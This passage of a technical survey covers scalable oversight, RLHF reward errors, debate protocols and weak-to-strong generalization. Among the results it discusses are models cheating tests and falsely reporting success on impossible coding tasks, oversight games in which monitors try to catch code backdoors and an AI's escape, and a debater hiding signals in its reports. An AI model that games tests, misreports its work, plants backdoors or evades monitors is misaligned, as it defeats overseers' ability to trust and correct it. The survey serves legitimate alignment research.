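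Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would sum to zero. In 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds could not come from any set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone ($p=0.008$). The effect is small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for noise, and pooling different voters and prompts could produce it without any lapse of attention. The test would also miss some of the most worrying errors, such as a consistent taste for concise answers, because they would leave the sums at zero.

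*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) makes a related argument by treating human feedback as a communication channel with limited capacity. It derives upper and lower bounds on the true risk, both of which depend on this capacity, and concludes that more labels or more optimization may not be enough. Measuring the capacity of a real feedback process remains an open problem.

### Learning from an evaluator who is mistaken

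Mistaken feedback can still be informative to someone who knows what the evaluator believed. In an early experiment, evaluators watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave it credit for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, the developers can conclude that the evaluators value grasping, and can then reward real grasps.

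Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each behaviour by a list of feature strengths $\lambda$ and the evaluator's values by a list of weights $R$, one per feature. The true value of the behaviour is the weighted sum $\langle\lambda,R\rangle$. The evaluator applies the same weights to the feature strengths they believe are present, $\epsilon$, so their feedback is $\langle\epsilon,R\rangle$. Developers who know $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ can recover the true values from this feedback if the true feature list of every possible behaviour is a linear combination of the lists the evaluator believed they saw. Otherwise, several different rewards may fit the feedback equally well.

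One example describes programs by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator scores four programs and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Since the evaluator never believes that a vulnerability is present, their dislike of vulnerabilities never affects a score, and a reward function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

Suppose the evaluator also scores a fifth program, which has the same true features as the misread one, and this time spots the vulnerability. If they value validity at +4 and a vulnerability at −5, they score the misread program 4 and the new one −1. Developers who assumed that the evaluator understood both would see contradictory scores for equivalent programs. Developers who know about the mistake can subtract the misread program's score from the new one's to recover the −5, then correct the 4 to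 −1.

The evaluator therefore doesn't have to be right every time, but they have to notice the feature at least once, and developers have to know when they did. The second condition is hard to meet, because developers who knew which vulnerabilities an evaluator had missed could often just point them out. Lang and Forré show that a broader belief model is enough if it can represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this. Xing's result suggests that information about beliefs will have to come from something other than the comparisons. One possibility is to record response times and eye movements, which Xing illustrates with data from a perceptual task.

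### Two worlds with the same labels

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate how much feedback it takes to overcome a bias on some prompts. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts are hard, and consider two possible worlds that disagree about which answers to those prompts are better. In one world, each label on a hard prompt favours the better answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$; in the other, with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be the average value lost by following the policy that suits the wrong world. Gaikwad's theorem is that any learner with $n$ queries has a worst-case shortfall of at least

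$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)},\qquad \kappa(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)\approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

If 1% of prompts are hard and their labels split 55 to 45, this bound halves about every 3,450 queries. With a 51 to 49 split, it halves about every 87,000. The bound shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate, so it describes estimation error, although the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", suggests a permanent gap.

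Gaikwad's remedy is a "calibration oracle" that identifies the hard prompts, so that the learner can ask for labels only on those and follow the majority. By the paper's calculation, this reduces the expected shortfall to $\eta$ within $\log(\gamma/\eta)/(2\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ queries. In the 55-to-45 case, reducing it to 1% of $\gamma$ would take about 92,000 prompts, of which the oracle would flag about 920 for labelling.

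However, the calculation has a flaw, and correcting it strengthens the case for capacity. Gaikwad's proof treats the learner as though it could see whether each label was correct, which would take an answer key. Suppose each hard prompt has two possible answers, left and right. In the first world, left is better and labels favour the better answer 55% of the time. In the second, right is better and labels favour the better answer 45% of the time. Left gets 55% of the labels in both worlds, so the labels can't show which answer is better.

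The lower bound is still true but far too weak. If the stakes are equal in both worlds, the worst-case shortfall is at least $\gamma/2$ however many labels the learner collects. The oracle doesn't help either, because knowing that a prompt is hard doesn't tell the learner which way its labels are biased. With only two possible worlds, a single trustworthy answer on a hard prompt would identify the true one, so a little better oversight achieves what no number of ordinary labels can. Real biases are more varied and would take more than one such answer. The working paper also describes simulations but reports no results from them.

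### When the reward network is too limited

Approximation error can also come from the network that imitates the annotators. Shi and colleagues isolate this source in the unlimited-data part of their analysis, because the labels there follow the true reward. The table compares the true value of the policies that RLHF and DPO produce in that setting.

| | Reward family contains the true reward | Reward family doesn't contain it |
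|---|---|---|
| Policy family contains the ideal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good, sometimes better |
| Policy family doesn't contain it | RLHF at least as good, sometimes better | Either can be better |

With a perfect reward model, RLHF finds the best policy that its network can express. DPO finds the policy that best fits the preferences, which may be a different policy when the network is limited. Collecting fresh comparisons during training doesn't always remove this difference. When the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform both.

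DPO therefore offers a way around a weak reward network, but such networks may seldom be the main problem. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. They explain that small reward models can be adequate because they only have to score finished answers, while a DPO policy has to encode at every token how good the possible continuations are. DPO also learns from the same comparisons as RLHF, so switching to it does not correct a flaw that the annotators missed. If capacity is the main limit, it is more likely to be the annotators' capacity than the reward network's.

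### Errors that survive review

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to a plan for using AI agents to do alignment research. Under the plan, each generation of agents would help assess whether the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be confidently wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

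Much of the research consists of judgement calls that have no clear criterion and that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour after deployment. If human approval is the training signal, training will remove the errors reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier errors, but here the first sign of an error might be the deployment of a misaligned system.

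Correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the next model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about six in a million. If they all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all mislead if it is, the chance is at least 10%. An eleventh paper relying on the same assumption wouldn't lower that minimum. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be more correlated than human research, because agents share weights, training data and reward models.

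This is an argument without experiments. Some of the evidence cited for it concerns errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those figures make it plausible that training rewards the appearance of success, but they don't show how many errors go undetected.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how overseers fare against stronger systems in four games. In Mafia, a social deduction game, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Backdoor Code, an overseer looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping. Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role, then fitted lines relating these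 ratings to the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* uses those lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 Elo points stronger. It was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, and it fell further as the gap widened. These figures assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

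In the main debate test, stronger models made better judges but not better debaters, which fits the view that the judge's ability is the limit. On another dataset, ability made little difference in either role. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. The adversaries in all four games were models prompted to play a part, and the success rates are extrapolated from straight lines. Engels and colleagues did not vary the number of labels or the amount of training, so their results show that capability gaps matter, but not that they matter more than data or search.

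### How debate extends a limited judge

One reply to the case for capacity is that a judge can decide who is right about a question the judge couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice says that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes", and Bob says she is wrong. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. Bob picks the half that he thinks contains an error, and they do the same with that half. After 20 rounds, one step remains for the judge to check. If Alice's answer is false, at least one half contains an error in every round, so Bob can always pick a half that has one. If she is honest throughout, he never finds an error. Irving and colleagues note that debate can extend a simulation to exponentially many steps when the judge can check one of them.

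The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for essentially every problem that debate can decide efficiently, there is a debate in which the judge inspects a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, that is about 20 bits times a constant.

The original theorem assumes optimal play, which could require an infeasible amount of computation from an honest debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win with high probability, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge consults human judgment only a few times. The tradeoff, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, is that the protocol covers a more limited class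 of problems.

All these results assume that the judge gets the last step right. Doubly-efficient debate treats human judgment as an "oracle" that the computation can consult, and defines the correct answer as the one the computation reaches with the oracle's help. The theorem therefore shows that a short debate can reproduce the outcome of a very long process of human deliberation. If people would miss a flaw at each step of that process, the debate won't expose it either.

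Debate therefore addresses limits on the judge's time and computing power better than limits on what the judge can recognize. It may still help with recognition in cases like the four-answer debate, where the judge could confirm an error once the critic pointed to it. In Xing's terms, the critic raises $\beta$, and Xing suggests judging oversight protocols by whether they raise it where it matters. Whether trained critics do this needs to be tested experimentally. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols would work for safety assessments, because some of the smaller questions would still need judgement that people lack, and because the answers would be correlated probabilities rather than steps in a deduction.

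*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies a different gap in the guarantee. It studies a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater reports, for each step of a random computation, the probability that the next bit is 1, and the opponent can challenge an inaccurate report. Both sides estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the rules have to tolerate small discrepancies. A debater can exploit this tolerance by shifting every report slightly up or down to signal something unrelated to the verdict.

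They prove that if the nudge $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's own probability of accepting. Here $d$ is at least 150 and grows with the computation's sensitivity to small changes. But over $T$ steps, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until the transcript reveals a fixed share of the hidden fact. With $d=150$ and a nudge near the limit, $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. In their example, a debater truthfully establishes that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

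A correct verdict doesn't limit what else the debate conveys to the judge. The theorem doesn't show that verdicts go wrong, or that a judge would notice the hints and act on them. None of the three gaps would include the harm it describes, because $V$ counts only the value of the answer. That harm would matter if debaters used the hints to influence the judge's later decisions.

Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the opponent challenge the average drift over many rounds. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a steady nudge of $1/(16d)$, and a nudge a quarter of that size takes 4,096 rounds. A debater who keeps nudging then wins at most one time in 150, while an honest one with a true claim wins at least three times in five. However, the verifier has to do more checking.

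### Students that outperform their supervisors

A separate reply is that the policy may learn to outperform its overseer. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model roughly at GPT-2's level, and added a term to the training objective that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. On language tasks, the resulting model performed close to GPT-3.5's level.

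A student's ability to outperform its supervisor is easiest to explain when the supervisor's mistakes are random. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of examples at random, a student that learns the overall pattern can be right nearly all the time. But if the supervisor always mislabels the same kind of example, the mistake is part of the pattern, and a strong student can learn it. The student's knowledge from pretraining doesn't come from these labels, so it could in principle resolve the ambiguity in Xing's model and in the two-world example. However, the student may learn to imitate the supervisor instead of relying on that knowledge.

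Burns and colleagues compared the weak supervisor's performance with that of a student trained on correct labels, and measured success by the share of this gap that the same student closed when it learned from the supervisor instead. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap. This task is the closest to ordinary reward modelling, so the result suggests that a weak supervisor can still limit the student's performance considerably there.

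Measuring the gap requires correct labels. For tasks that are hard to judge, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having experts supply the labels, in experiments much like sandwiching. These experiments could show whether a student avoids its supervisor's systematic mistakes, but only for mistakes that somebody can already recognize.

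## The case that data and coverage are the main limit

An overseer may be capable of the right judgment but not have learned it. A reward model may have been trained on too few comparisons, or on many comparisons but very few involving the kind of answer the policy ends up giving. In either case, the annotators and the reward network could be good enough, but the training data needs more labels or labels on different answers. Standard tests can miss the problem because the test answers usually come from the same source as the training answers.

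### Low test error and a bad policy

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. Suppose the reward model's training and test data come from a distribution $D$ over prompts and answers. The expected error of a learned reward $\hat r$ is its average distance from the true reward $r$, as a fraction of the range of $r$. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible policy, on a scale where 0 is the best and 1 is the worst. For an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, the distribution $D$ is safe if

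$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat r-r|}{\mathrm{range}(r)}\right]\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)<L$$

for every learned reward $\hat r$ and every policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for it.

Fluri and colleagues show that if $D$ gives every possible answer some probability, then for any $L$ above zero there is an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make $D$ safe. For a single prompt, any $\varepsilon<L\,D_{\min}/\sqrt2$ is enough, where $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest answer. But if $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are fixed in advance, $D$ is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and its answers together have a probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$. They call the resulting failure error–regret mismatch.

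In their example, a chatbot receives a dangerous request. The reward model has learned to penalize harmful answers, but its data contains almost no harmful answers written with a cat emoji in place of every space. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Answer | True reward | Share of data | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Harmful, plain English | 0 | 0.099 | 0 |
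| Harmful, with emoji | 0 | 0.001 | 1.1 |

The expected error is 0.0011, because the one wrong score applies to a thousandth of the data. The policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the emoji answer, so its regret is 1. With $L=1$, the formula guarantees safety below an error of about 0.0007. The actual threshold in this example is 0.001, the error at which the emoji answer ties with refusal.

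Labelling more answers at random is a slow way to find such a mistake. If the emoji answer makes up one in a thousand answers, it takes about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it makes up one in a million, it takes about 3 million. A developer who thought of the style could write a few examples and get them labelled the same day, but there are many styles to think of. If at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies have no answers in common, where $\varepsilon$ is the error tolerance, every data distribution is unsafe. At a tolerance of 1%, a hundred separate harmful styles are enough, because at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less.

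A KL penalty helps less than one might expect. Suppose the shares in the table are also the starting policy's probabilities, and the penalty weight $\tau$ is 0.1. The emoji answer then needs a learned reward of about 1.9 to take 90% of the probability, which raises the expected error to 0.0019. If the starting policy gave that answer once in a million times, it would need a learned reward of about 2.6, but the expected error would be only 0.0000026. The required reward grows with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the answer's weight in the expected error falls in proportion to its probability. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for RLHF: the data are unsafe if, for every prompt, there is a bad answer that the starting policy gives rarely enough. Their positive result for penalized training is also weaker, since it guarantees only that the final policy beats the starting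 one. Aouad and colleagues' joint scaling law for labels and KL budget describes how the two interact on average, not in the worst case.

These theorems show that a bad reward model exists within the error tolerance, not that training is likely to produce it. A network that has learned to score harmful answers low in English will probably score them low in many other styles too. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and call their results weak evidence that current techniques aren't ready for high-stakes uses. The theorems also don't depend on why the error is $\varepsilon$. It could come from a shortage of labels or from a network that can't reach a lower error, so the theorems support the case for coverage more directly than the case for more data. Coverage also depends on more than the data, because which rare answers matter depends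 on which answers the policy comes to favor during training.

### Choosing what to label

For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues found a set of linear constraints that a distribution $D$ satisfies exactly when it is safe. The constraints depend on the true reward, so nobody can compute them for a real task. Practical methods instead estimate how much the reward model would learn from each possible comparison.

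Liu and colleagues describe the usual calculation. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between two answers, and the current model predicts that the first will win with probability $p$. The Fisher information from that comparison, which measures how much it narrows down the weights, is

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}.$$

An even match has a factor of 0.25, and a match that the model expects to go 95 to 5 has a factor of 0.0475, about a fifth as much. The amount of information also depends on the annotator. If each annotator's reliability multiplies the difference in reward, an annotator who is twice as reliable provides four times the information on an even match.

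In the emoji example, this method would compare the emoji answer with a refusal, because their learned scores are close (1.1 and 1). It could do this only if the candidate pool contained an emoji answer. If the reward model had scored the emoji answer 5 instead, the comparison would look nearly settled and the method would skip it. Active learning is therefore good at resolving comparisons the reward model is uncertain about, but poor at finding its confident mistakes.

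Labels can also go out of date. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated reward checkers, describes one checker that works without an answer key. It rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but this fell to 17% as the models producing the answers got stronger. Fresh labels on the stronger models' answers might restore its accuracy. However, stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot, and then the checker's capacity would be the limit.

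### Scoring uncertain answers low

When developers can't label everything, they can make the policy cautious about what nobody has labelled. This approach, called pessimism, lowers an answer's score in proportion to the overseer's uncertainty about it. A pessimistic policy therefore prefers an answer with a slightly lower score if that score is much more certain.

An ordinary reward model returns one number and gives no measure of uncertainty, so a common method is to train several and see whether they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for combining them. With $\tau$ again the KL penalty weight, the pessimistic score is

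$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the models' scores. The approximation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose ten reward models all score the refusal 1, while eight score the emoji answer 1.5 and two score it 0. The emoji answer has the higher mean, 1.2, so a policy trained on the average would choose it. At $\tau=0.1$, its pessimistic score is 0.16, below the refusal's score of 1. The approximation based on the mean and variance gives −0.6, which is too pessimistic because it is lower than any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because small ensembles provide little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of about 71% for five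 models.

A 2026 guarantee makes the benefit precise. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a cautious version of DPO on each. To combine the resulting policies, they give each answer roughly the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, then rescale. An answer that only some of the policies favour therefore becomes unlikely. With $N$ comparisons, the result falls short of any chosen policy $\pi^*$, in true reward minus the KL penalty, by at most about

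$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*e^{R_{\max}}|X||A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},\qquad C^*=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a|x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|x)}\right],$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|X|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible prompts and answers, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of labelled answers. The formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors.

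The important term is $C^*$, which depends only on how well the data cover the policy one would like to match. In the emoji example, that policy always refuses, and $C^*$ is about 1.1. Guarantees for ordinary DPO use the largest value of the same expression over all policies. Here that value is 1,000, for the policy that always gives the emoji answer. The bound grows with the square root of this term, so the difference is a factor of about 30. With pessimism, developers need good coverage of good answers but no longer of every bad one.

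The theorem applies only when the method treats every prompt and answer as a separate entry in a table. With realistic numbers of possible answers, the $|A|^2$ term makes the bound too large to be useful. The theorem also requires an impractical number of models, such as 67 for 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each and a 5% failure rate. Barla and colleagues used two or three in their main experiments, and adding more sometimes made the results worse because each model then had less data. Even so, their method improved and then levelled off, while ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method's answers beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier pessimistic methods.

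Pessimism can't correct a mistake that every member of the ensemble shares. If annotators consistently miss a flaw, models trained on different subsets of their labels will agree and all be wrong. Pessimism therefore addresses the estimation gap but not the approximation gap. It also penalizes good answers for being unfamiliar, which keeps the policy close to what people have already labelled.

### Debaters who have to learn the judge's standard

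Most theory about debate assumes that both debaters know how the judge decides. In training, they have to work this out from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, treat this as a learning problem. Each round $t$ goes as follows:

1. A question $x_t$ with a yes-or-no answer arrives.
2. The proposer gives an answer $\hat y_t$.
3. The proposer and the critic take turns, making $n$ arguments each.
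4. Both see the judge's verdict $\tilde y_t$, which depends on the question and the arguments.

The correct answer $y_t$ stays hidden. After $T$ rounds, the number of mistakes is

$$M(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_t\ne y_t].$$

The judge is reliable in the sense that, for every question, a proposer with the correct answer has arguments that win no matter how the critic replies. The debaters know a class of possible judges that includes the real one, but they don't know which one it is. A verdict therefore gives them less information than a label would. A proposer can lose with the right answer because it chose a weak argument, and it isn't told whether its answer or its argument was at fault.

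The debate learning dimension measures how hard a class of judges is to learn. Imagine a tree that branches on every answer and debate the debaters could choose, with the verdict and the next question chosen against them. Each path must be consistent with at least one judge in the class. For a tree $\mathcal T$ and a path $q$ through it, let $m(h,q)$ be the number of mistakes on that path if $h$ gives the correct answers, where $h$ ranges over the possibilities $H_q$ that the verdicts haven't ruled out. The dimension is

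$$d=\sup_{\mathcal T}\ \min_{q\in\mathcal T}\ \max_{h\in H_q}\ m(h,q).$$

Lechner and colleagues prove that $d$ is exactly the number of mistakes the best deterministic strategy makes in the worst case when the two debaters cooperate. The maximum over $h$ is needed because the debaters never see the correct answers, so they must track how many mistakes they would have made under every remaining possibility.

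Cooperating debaters can choose both sides' arguments to make the verdict informative, while opposed debaters choose theirs to win. The paper's example has one special question and infinitely many numbered ones. The judge always decides the special question correctly, whatever the debaters say. The answer to every numbered question is no, but if the critic objects, the proposer wins only by picking the right one of two arguments, and the right one varies unpredictably from question to question. Cooperating debaters answer no to every numbered question and learn the answer to the special question from the judge's first verdict on it, so they make at most one mistake.

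An opposed proposer loses on average half of its debates on new numbered questions, however well it plays, so its worst-case expected loss over $T$ rounds is $T/2$. A proposer that always guesses at random on the special question has the same worst case. It is therefore also optimal by this standard, even though it is wrong half the time if the special question keeps coming up.

The example shows that playing optimally against an opponent doesn't guarantee learning. Lechner and colleagues go further and describe learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases, which the example doesn't show. A proposer that remembers the first verdict on the special question makes at most one mistake there, and its worst-case loss is also $T/2$.

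A critic can't avoid losing when the proposer has the right answer and an irrefutable argument, so Lechner and colleagues have the critic aim for low regret, which is its losses excluding those rounds. They prove that the number of mistakes is at most the two debaters' combined regret. Total losses would be a poor target because every critic has the same worst-case total, even one that always helps the proposer win. In one of their examples, such a critic lets the proposer keep a wrong answer forever with probability 1/4, while a critic that always objects limits the expected number of mistakes to 1.5.

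The paper suggests cooperating debaters as an underexplored direction for training. However, its debaters share the goal of minimizing $M(T)$, which developers couldn't use as a reward because nobody observes it. If developers instead rewarded two models jointly for the judge's approval, the models could increase their reward by misleading the judge together, which opposition between debaters is meant to prevent.

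### What corrupted verdicts cost

The lower bound for debate comes from a case where one question comes up repeatedly and there are $4d$ possible arguments. If the correct answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, the judge says yes only when one particular argument appears. Cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so they can try them all in $2d$ rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make $d$ mistakes.

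Suppose an adversary changes the first $k$ yes verdicts to no. The debaters have to try each argument $k+1$ times before they can rule it out, and until then they can't tell whether the correct answer is yes or no. On average, they make at least about $dk/2$ mistakes. The published proof gives nearly $dk$ because it treats the two answers as equally likely even after the debaters have ruled out many arguments. Correcting this halves the figure, which is still proportional to $dk$. For any class of judges with dimension $d$, a randomized strategy makes at most $16dk$ mistakes on average.

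In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct label after every round, apart from $k$ corrupted ones. If it could learn with $\ell$ mistakes from clean labels, it makes at most

$$k+O\left(\sqrt{k\ell}+\ell\right)$$

with corrupted ones. Take $d=\ell=10$ and 1,000 corruptions in 100,000 rounds. The ordinary learner makes about 1,000 mistakes plus a multiple of 110, for an error rate near 1%. The debaters may make 5,000, or 5%. Most verdicts in the debate example carry little information, so corrupting one of the few informative ones wastes the whole search that led to it.

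Real judges are unlikely to err the way the adversary does. It sees the arguments before deciding whether to interfere, and it uses every corruption on the one argument that matters. A judge who rejected winning arguments at random 1% of the time would reject the same one twice in a row only once in 10,000 tries, so asking the judge a few times would solve the problem.

In another of the paper's examples, the corrupted rounds are random. Debaters who pick their arguments at random get a correct verdict three-quarters of the time, and they can follow the majority of past verdicts. Without corruption, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the process lasts. If corruption makes a random third of the verdicts wrong, the correct share falls to one half, the verdicts carry no information, and the debaters are wrong half the time forever. At a corruption rate of 10%, 67.5%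 of verdicts are still correct, and the same calculation gives fewer than 17 mistakes on average. Learning in this example fails only when the corruption rate reaches one third, which is well above the error rate one would hope for in a judge.

Experiments with automated checkers also suggest that random errors do limited damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and reversed the test results for all of its answers to randomly chosen problems. Reversing 20% lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty was larger than one point. Independent errors in individual answers or tests did more harm, lowering the score by about four points at a rate of 10%. When a small language model judged the programs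 instead, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704. Plesner and colleagues redrew the random errors each time a problem came up, so their controlled tests contain no persistent blind spots.

Other studies found that wrong labels can do more harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that most models tolerated 30% wrong labels, but some combinations of model and task degraded at 50% while others tolerated 70%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found lasting harm at 50% noise, and none of five improved algorithms reduced it. The type of error may explain part of the disagreement. According to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in the second study were the model's own wrong answers, so training on them pushed it towards mistakes it already tended to make.

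In the survey's most extreme case, an arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the same kind of loophole worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. These results fit Lechner and colleagues' claim that the harm depends on which verdicts are wrong as well as how many, which seems to be the part of their argument most relevant to real judges. But these checkers compare an answer with a key or run a program rather than judge a debate, and the value of $d$ for a human or language-model judge is unknown.

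### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers with a fixed budget can buy many unreliable labels or fewer reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this tradeoff on yes-or-no language tasks. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one. The weak labels came from a half-billion-parameter model. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

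| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The best choice was to buy only weak labels on a very small budget and only correct labels on a large one. At $257, the best mixture was about 1,200 weak labels and 140 correct ones. Mallen and Belrose explain that weak labels initially move the model in the right direction, but stop helping as training on them converges. After that, money is better spent on correct labels. Asking for correct labels on the examples where the model was least certain raised accuracy at $257 from 77% to 79%, a gain within the margin of error.

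Larger students needed fewer labels. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, while 256 brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. This suggests a shortage of labels matters less as pretrained models improve, at least when the task is to draw out knowledge the model already has. The experiments covered only classification and didn't test whether any method could reach 99% accuracy. A reward model that a policy will optimize against may need to be more than 99% accurate on rare answers.

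*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) refines the tradeoff by treating it as a statistical design problem. It assigns each item at random to one of three label types, with probabilities chosen to minimize the variance of the final estimate while keeping the expected cost within budget. Minimizing variance is right when the errors are random, but it doesn't account for any bias that the cheap labels share. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that an estimate that mixes two biased sources generally won't approach the truth, however much data there is. If one scale reads two kilograms too heavy and another reads five, every weighted average of their readings is at least two kilograms too heavy.

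Another approach is to discard the weak labels that are likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, give each weak label a trust score and train the student only on labels with high scores. On tasks covering world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the students matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct labels. The filtered students could then label data for the next round, which increased the gains. Filtering works well if the weak labeller gets some examples of every kind right. If it gets every example of one kind wrong, a perfect filter would discard all of those labels, and the student would learn nothing about that kind from the remaining data.

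## The case that search decides the outcome

The case for search rests on two claims. The first is that training often falls well short of the optimum. Training can only reward answers that the policy tries, so a good overseer can still produce a poor policy if the policy never tries the answers the overseer would score highest. The second is that the path training takes determines how much harm the overseer's mistakes do, because the harm depends on whether training finds the wrongly scored answers or different ones.

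### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

PPO is one of a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods. They sample answers, make the ones that score above the policy's average more likely, and make the others less likely. If every answer the policy is likely to give gets nearly the same score, these methods have little to work with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, which is half the average squared difference in reward between two answers drawn independently from the policy:

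$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\right].$$

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 has the same accuracy as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49, but the variance of the reward is 0.25 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

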